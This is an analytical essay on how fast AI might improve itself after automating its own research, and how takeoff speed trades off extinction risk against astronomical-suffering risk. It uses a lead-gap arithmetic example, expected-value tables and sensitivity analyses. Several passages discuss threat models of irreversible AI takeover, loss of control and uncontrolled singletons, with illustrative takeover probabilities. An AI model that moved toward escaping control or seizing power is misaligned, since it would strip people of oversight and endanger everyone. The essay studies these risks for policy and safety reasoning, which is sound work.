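AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up any further. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into five years, though a shortage of something other than research would eventually end this pattern. If each takes 10% longer, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

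METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away.

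Companies have also been spending much more, which is one reason for doubt. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They don't establish how much came from AI. They and METR could both be right, since money pays for staff, data and experiments as well as training. If spending levelled off and progress kept accelerating, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

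An older objection is that better technology has always helped to build the next generation of technology. Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* quotes an example Naam gave in 2010, that Intel used its faster chips to design even faster ones without its growth exploding. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents were working on software, they would soon be waiting for hardware and energy. The obvious reply is that Intel always needed human engineers, whereas AI might replace them. METR's results on judgement matter here because people limit how fast the feedback loop can run for as long as they have to choose the research directions.

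Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that, for real research tasks, this predicted length is more than 100 times too long.

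People disagree even more about what comes next. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that some people expect AI to become vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, while others expect this to take years because AI must also automate factories and chip production. She suspects that most people who doubt AI could cause extinction expect no takeoff at all, even if they expect human-level AI soon.

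### How far ahead is the leader?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this from an essay in which he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) gives similar figures. The figures are one developer's estimate, from an essay calling for new laws on AI development.

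The ranking of the leading AI companies also seems easy to change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost much of "a several-month model lead" by holding Claude Mythos back from February to June. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Public rankings compare only released models, so two companies that look level could be months apart if one has a better model it hasn't released. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the training delay took place. Estimating the leader's margin therefore requires the kind of access METR had, but at several companies during the same months.

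A narrow lead today makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because rivals can reach each new stage before the leader has had long to exploit it. But a short burst of self-improvement could greatly widen a lead of weeks. Suppose developer A is six weeks ahead of developer B, and each starts progressing ten times as fast once it has built a certain model. In the six weeks before B builds that model, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 60 weeks at the old rate. B then speeds up too, but A stays that far ahead. Its lead is then equal to about 14 months of progress at the old rate, which is more than Amodei's estimate of the present gap between American and Chinese developers.

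Whether such a lead would make A a singleton depends on what A could do with it. Cotra thinks a country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead gave it weapons centuries ahead of theirs, but not if it gave it only slightly better software.

The effect of a waiting period on the gap depends on which developers wait. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. If only A waited 14 days in the example, it would make 2 weeks of ordinary progress and then 40 weeks' worth of fast progress before B reached A's starting point, so A's lead would be 42 weeks instead of 60. If both waited equally long, A's lead would still grow to 60 weeks, only later. The law would give people time to study each model, but it wouldn't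 prevent the leader from pulling away.

The gap might also stay small because rivals copy the leader's methods, steal its models or buy access to them. Vinding agrees with Robin Hanson that fast growth is more likely to involve many AI systems improving together, like an economy, than one system improving alone. This was the main disagreement in Hanson's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would take off suddenly.

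### What to look for

Since a fast takeoff can still be continuous, the most useful observations are those that separate one developer's sudden jump from a general speed-up:

| What to watch | For a discontinuous takeoff | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores, including unreleased models | One developer jumps far above its own trend and everyone else's | Several developers speed up together |
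| Spending | Progress keeps accelerating after spending levels off | Progress speeds up only when spending does |
| Research judgement | AI suddenly becomes good at choosing what to study | AI improves gradually and people still make the main choices |
| Followers | The leader's margin grows with each model | Rivals match each new model within a few months |

On this evidence, the period up to December 2026 looks more like a continuous acceleration than a jump, though METR measured only one company and the estimates of how far ahead the leader is are much weaker. The spending test can't be applied yet because companies are still increasing their investment.

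Cotra also suggests watching physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. If progress in these areas speeds up greatly before AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work, that is evidence for a slower takeoff. But little change in physical technology doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. On the fast-takeoff view, software improves for months with little visible effect, and then a vastly superhuman AI makes centuries of technological progress within months or even days.

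## What takeoff speed does to both risks taken together

A slow takeoff could make extinction less likely and astronomical suffering more likely. Anyone who cares about both risks therefore needs to know the size of each effect as well as its direction.

### Speed and extinction

The main reason to expect more extinction risk from a fast takeoff is that it leaves less time to find and fix faults. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that safety researchers don't yet know what form advanced AI will take, so a lot of their present work may not help. In a slow takeoff they could study something much closer to the real danger, which might make their work several times as valuable. Many more people would also see the danger as imminent, and perhaps hundreds of times as much work would go into preventing it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore favour pushing towards a slow takeoff. But they want today's technical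 research to prepare for a fast one, because little other work would get done in time if takeoff were fast.

The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a reason to care about continuity too. Developers may have to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and this is less likely to work if the next one is far more capable. The post reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has written that many people there think the safest combination is human-level AI soon, followed by a slow takeoff. If human-level AI arrives early, there may be less spare computing power for a sudden jump, and fewer developers who have to agree to slow down. One commenter objects that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

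The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks governments could partly choose the speed of takeoff. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes a scenario in which an 18-month takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and suggests that regulation could cut this to about 40% by slowing development whenever the risk was too high. The figures are illustrative, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo also advocates an international plan that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development instead of a race.

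However, slowing down adds risk if AI is dangerous for as long as people use it. The economist Li Gan (2026) separates two kinds of danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. *State hazard* comes from using a model of a given ability, so it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model, so it depends on how far ability rises, however long that takes.

Suppose takeoff has six stages. Each month carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each move to the next stage carries a 5% risk. With three months per stage, the total risk is about 39%. With six months per stage, it is about 49% if nobody learns anything in the extra time. If safety research halves both the monthly and per-move risks from the start, the total risk with six months per stage is about 28%.

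Gan finds the same pattern in a more detailed model based on the AI Futures Project's figures. One rule cuts the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 7.7%, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions of the model where safety research works, similar rules lower it by 15 to 71 points. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and Gan describes the magnitudes as judgements rather than estimates.

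A slow takeoff also gives rivals more time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs about a year to catch up. If the leader only slows down near the end of takeoff, the two may reach the most dangerous stage at about the same time. In Gan's example, two rules that slow the leader late in takeoff lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world as a whole. This complicates the AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more to help with safety.

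Other dangers also continue while people wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, such as engineered diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people now alive and sets aside digital minds, so his results don't cover s-risks. Haggstrom, replying in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent.

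People who expect a gradual takeoff can still be pessimistic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has long expected one, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants "extreme caution" about the pace of AI development and expects developers to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

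On balance, a slower takeoff probably lowers extinction risk if people use the time well and rivals slow down too. Neither condition is certain.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Takeoff ends in one of three ways, and each has its own chance of leading to astronomical suffering:

| Outcome | Share if fast | Share if slow | Chance of astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
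| Multipolar | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Uncontrolled singleton | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Controlled singleton | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

To find the total chance of astronomical suffering, multiply each share by the chance beside it and add the results:

- Fast: 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0115
- Slow: 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.021

The risk of astronomical suffering is 1.15% after a fast takeoff and 2.1% after a slow one. Most of the difference comes from conflict between rival powers, so it depends on the 0.03 in the first row, which is the probability that a multipolar outcome leads to astronomical suffering. If we call that probability *m*, the risk is 0.2*m* + 0.0055 after a fast takeoff and 0.6*m* + 0.003 after a slow one. The two risks are equal when *m* is 0.00625, or one in 160. If *m* is lower than that, the slow takeoff is safer in this respect as well, because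 it produces fewer singletons.

Better bargaining between AIs could bring *m* below that point. If *m* starts at 0.03, methods such as surrogate goals would have to prevent about 79% of the cases to get it there.

### Adding extinction

Suppose the probability of extinction is 0.30 after a fast takeoff and 0.15 after a slow one, and the probability of astronomical suffering is 0.0115 after a fast takeoff and 0.021 after a slow one. For simplicity, assume that the two never happen together and that every other future is good. The probability of a good future is then 1 − 0.30 − 0.0115 = 0.6885 after a fast takeoff and 1 − 0.15 − 0.021 = 0.829 after a slow one.

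To compare the two speeds, we also need to value the outcomes. Let extinction be worth 0, a good future 1, and a future with astronomical suffering −*k*. The expected values are:

- Fast: 0.6885 − 0.0115*k*
- Slow: 0.829 − 0.021*k*

The slow takeoff gains 0.1405 from additional good futures and loses 0.0095*k* from additional suffering. It is better if *k* is below 0.1405 ÷ 0.0095, or about 14.8.

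The number *k* measures how bad the suffering outcome is relative to how good the good future is. At *k* = 1, an even chance of either is worth the same as extinction. *k* depends on both a person's exchange rate between suffering and happiness and the amount of suffering in the outcome. For someone with an exchange rate of 2, *k* would be 2 if the outcome had as much suffering as the good future has happiness, and 20 if it had ten times as much.

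People can find their own *k* by imagining a choice between certain extinction and a gamble that ends in either a good future or the suffering outcome. Someone who would accept at most a 6.3% chance of the suffering outcome has a *k* of about 14.8. Someone who would refuse the gamble even at 1% has a *k* above 99, and so would prefer the fast takeoff in this example.

The result is very different on a view that gives happy lives no weight. The good future is then worth 0, the same as extinction, so only the suffering terms affect the comparison. The fast takeoff is better at every positive *k*. It would still be better if it made extinction certain, as long as its chance of astronomical suffering stayed the same.

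But few people who hold such a view are indifferent to the killing of everyone now alive. If one of them values extinction at −1 and a good future at 0, the slow takeoff is better when *k* is below 0.15 ÷ 0.0095, or about 15.8. This threshold is almost the same as before, but *k* is now how many times as bad the suffering outcome is as eight billion deaths. If 10¹⁶ minds suffered around a single star, there would be more than a million of them for every person killed, so this person would probably put *k* far above 15.8 and still prefer the fast takeoff.

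### Which inputs decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Suffering risk if fast | Suffering risk if slow | The slow takeoff is better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15% | 2.1% | if *k* is below 14.8 |
| Multipolar chance 10% instead of 3% | 2.55% | 6.3% | if *k* is below 3 |
| Multipolar chance 1% | 0.75% | 0.9% | if *k* is below 99 |
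| Multipolar chance 0.5% | 0.65% | 0.6% | at every *k* |
| Uncontrolled singleton chance 5% instead of 0.5% | 3.4% | 3% | at every *k* |
| Controlled singleton chance 5% instead of 1% | 2.35% | 2.9% | if *k* is below 26 |
| Extinction after a slow takeoff 25% instead of 15% | 1.15% | 2.1% | if *k* is below 4.3 |
| Extinction after a slow takeoff 35% | 1.15% | 2.1% | at no *k* |

Which speed has the lower suffering risk depends most on the chance of suffering in a multipolar outcome. That chance would have to fall to about a fifth of its original value to reverse which speed has the lower risk. To have the same effect, the chance of suffering under an uncontrolled singleton would have to rise more than sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%, and the chance under a controlled singleton more than tenfold, to 10.5%.

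Which takeoff has the higher suffering risk does not depend much on the exact shares assumed for each outcome. If the slow takeoff has fewer multipolar outcomes and more singletons, with half of the singletons controlled, its suffering risk falls below the fast takeoff's only when its multipolar share drops from 60% to less than 18%. That is lower than the fast takeoff's own share of 20%. So the slow takeoff has the higher suffering risk as long as slow takeoffs leave several powers more often than fast ones do and conflict is much more dangerous than a singleton.

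The overall verdict depends just as much on the difference between the extinction risks of fast and slow takeoff. Only the difference matters, so extinction risks of 80% and 65% would give the same threshold for *k* as 30% and 15%. If racing and longer exposure made extinction more likely under a slow takeoff, a slow takeoff would be worse on both risks, however one weighed extinction against suffering.

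### What the model leaves out

The example gives every suffering outcome the same value, although some could be far worse than others. DiGiovanni argues that the case for concentrating on s-risks depends on these differences in severity. On his view, moving from the worst futures to a typical one would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a typical future to one with none.

Even if the probabilities are agreed, which takeoff is better can depend on how bad each kind of suffering is. If suffering from conflict were ten times as bad as suffering under a singleton, perhaps because the cruelty was deliberate, the slow takeoff would be better only if *k* for suffering under a singleton was below about 1.2. But if a singleton's greater resources made its suffering outcomes more than 4.8 times as bad as those from conflict, the slow takeoff would have less expected suffering as well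 as a lower risk of extinction.

The example also assigns the same value to every good future, meaning any future with neither extinction nor astronomical suffering, even one in which people live as an AI's pets. If a slow takeoff often led to futures like that, its larger share of "good" futures would be worth less.

Another simplification is that takeoff speed changes only how likely each outcome is, not how dangerous it is. A slow takeoff might give people time to develop safer ways for AIs to bargain. If that lowered the chance of suffering in a multipolar outcome from 3% to 1.4%, and the chance after a fast takeoff stayed at 3%, slow and fast takeoffs would carry about the same suffering risk.

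The inputs may also share causes. Suppose nobody knows whether the world's leading powers will trust each other. If they do, a slow takeoff has a 30% chance of a multipolar outcome, and that outcome has a 1% chance of leading to astronomical suffering. If they don't, the figures are 90% and 5%. With even odds of trust, the averages are still 60% and 3%. Multiplying those averages gives 1.8%, but the true chance of suffering from conflict is 2.4%. Powers that trust each other might instead be more willing to live side by side, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely with trust than without it. If the 30% and 90% were swapped for that reason, the true chance would be 1.2%. Multiplying separate estimates of the inputs could therefore give the wrong total even if every estimate is right.

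The example's most serious omission is probably suffering after human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone could go on to create suffering minds. If some share of the extinctions in the example turned into suffering outcomes in this way, adding to the suffering already counted, the fast takeoff's suffering risk would rise twice as much as the slow takeoff's, because it has twice as many extinctions. If that share were above 6.3%, the slow takeoff would have the lower suffering risk and be better at every positive *k*.

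This could greatly weaken the case for a fast takeoff, which is strongest for people who expect an uncontrolled AI to leave the universe nearly empty.

### Can such uncertain numbers guide action?

These calculations may be no use for deciding what to do. DiGiovanni discusses a general form of this doubt, which philosophers call *cluelessness*. The chance of an s-risk may depend on so many unpredictable events that nobody can tell whether an action today will raise or lower it. A law that slowed American AI companies by a year might lead to a treaty, or it might let a more ruthless government get ahead. Small improvements may also fail to add up, because later events could stop or reverse them.

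In the example, someone who can say only that *m* lies between 0.1% and 10% can't tell which speed has the lower suffering risk. The slow takeoff is safer by 0.21 percentage points if *m* is 0.1%, but the fast one is safer by 3.75 points if *m* is 10%.

A person willing to average over her uncertainty can still get an answer. Suppose she is 90% sure that conflict between AIs never leads to astronomical suffering, but sees a 10% chance that it does in one multipolar outcome in ten. Her average for *m* is 1%, which is above the break-even point of 0.625%. The fast takeoff therefore has the lower expected suffering risk, even though she thinks it probably has the higher actual risk. But someone who is clueless will object that the 90% is itself a guess, and that 95% would lower the average to 0.5% and reverse the answer.

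One of DiGiovanni's two replies relies on lock-in. If some of the states that the world could become locked into are more prone to s-risks than others, people only have to predict which state their actions make more likely in the near future, not what will happen over the next million years.

This reply applies well to takeoff, because takeoff may determine whether a singleton forms and what its goals are. But it helps more with the shares in the worked example than with the chances of suffering in each outcome. DiGiovanni concedes that it might be very hard to tell which lasting states are more prone to s-risks, and someone choosing between a fast and a slow takeoff would need to know that.

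His other reply resembles the option-value argument. People today could make it easier for later, better-informed people to prevent s-risks, for instance by promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. People living through a slow takeoff could observe how real AI systems bargain instead of guessing at *m*. But this reply, too, works only if the people in power want to prevent suffering.

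A more practical response is to look for actions that help at either speed. Halving *m* from 3% to 1.5% lowers the suffering risk by 0.3 percentage points after a fast takeoff and by 0.9 after a slow one. Research on preventing conflict between AIs could still backfire, but deciding whether to do it doesn't require knowing which speed is better. If takeoff is slow, halving *m* reduces the suffering risk almost as much as switching to a fast takeoff would, without adding 15 percentage points to the risk of extinction.
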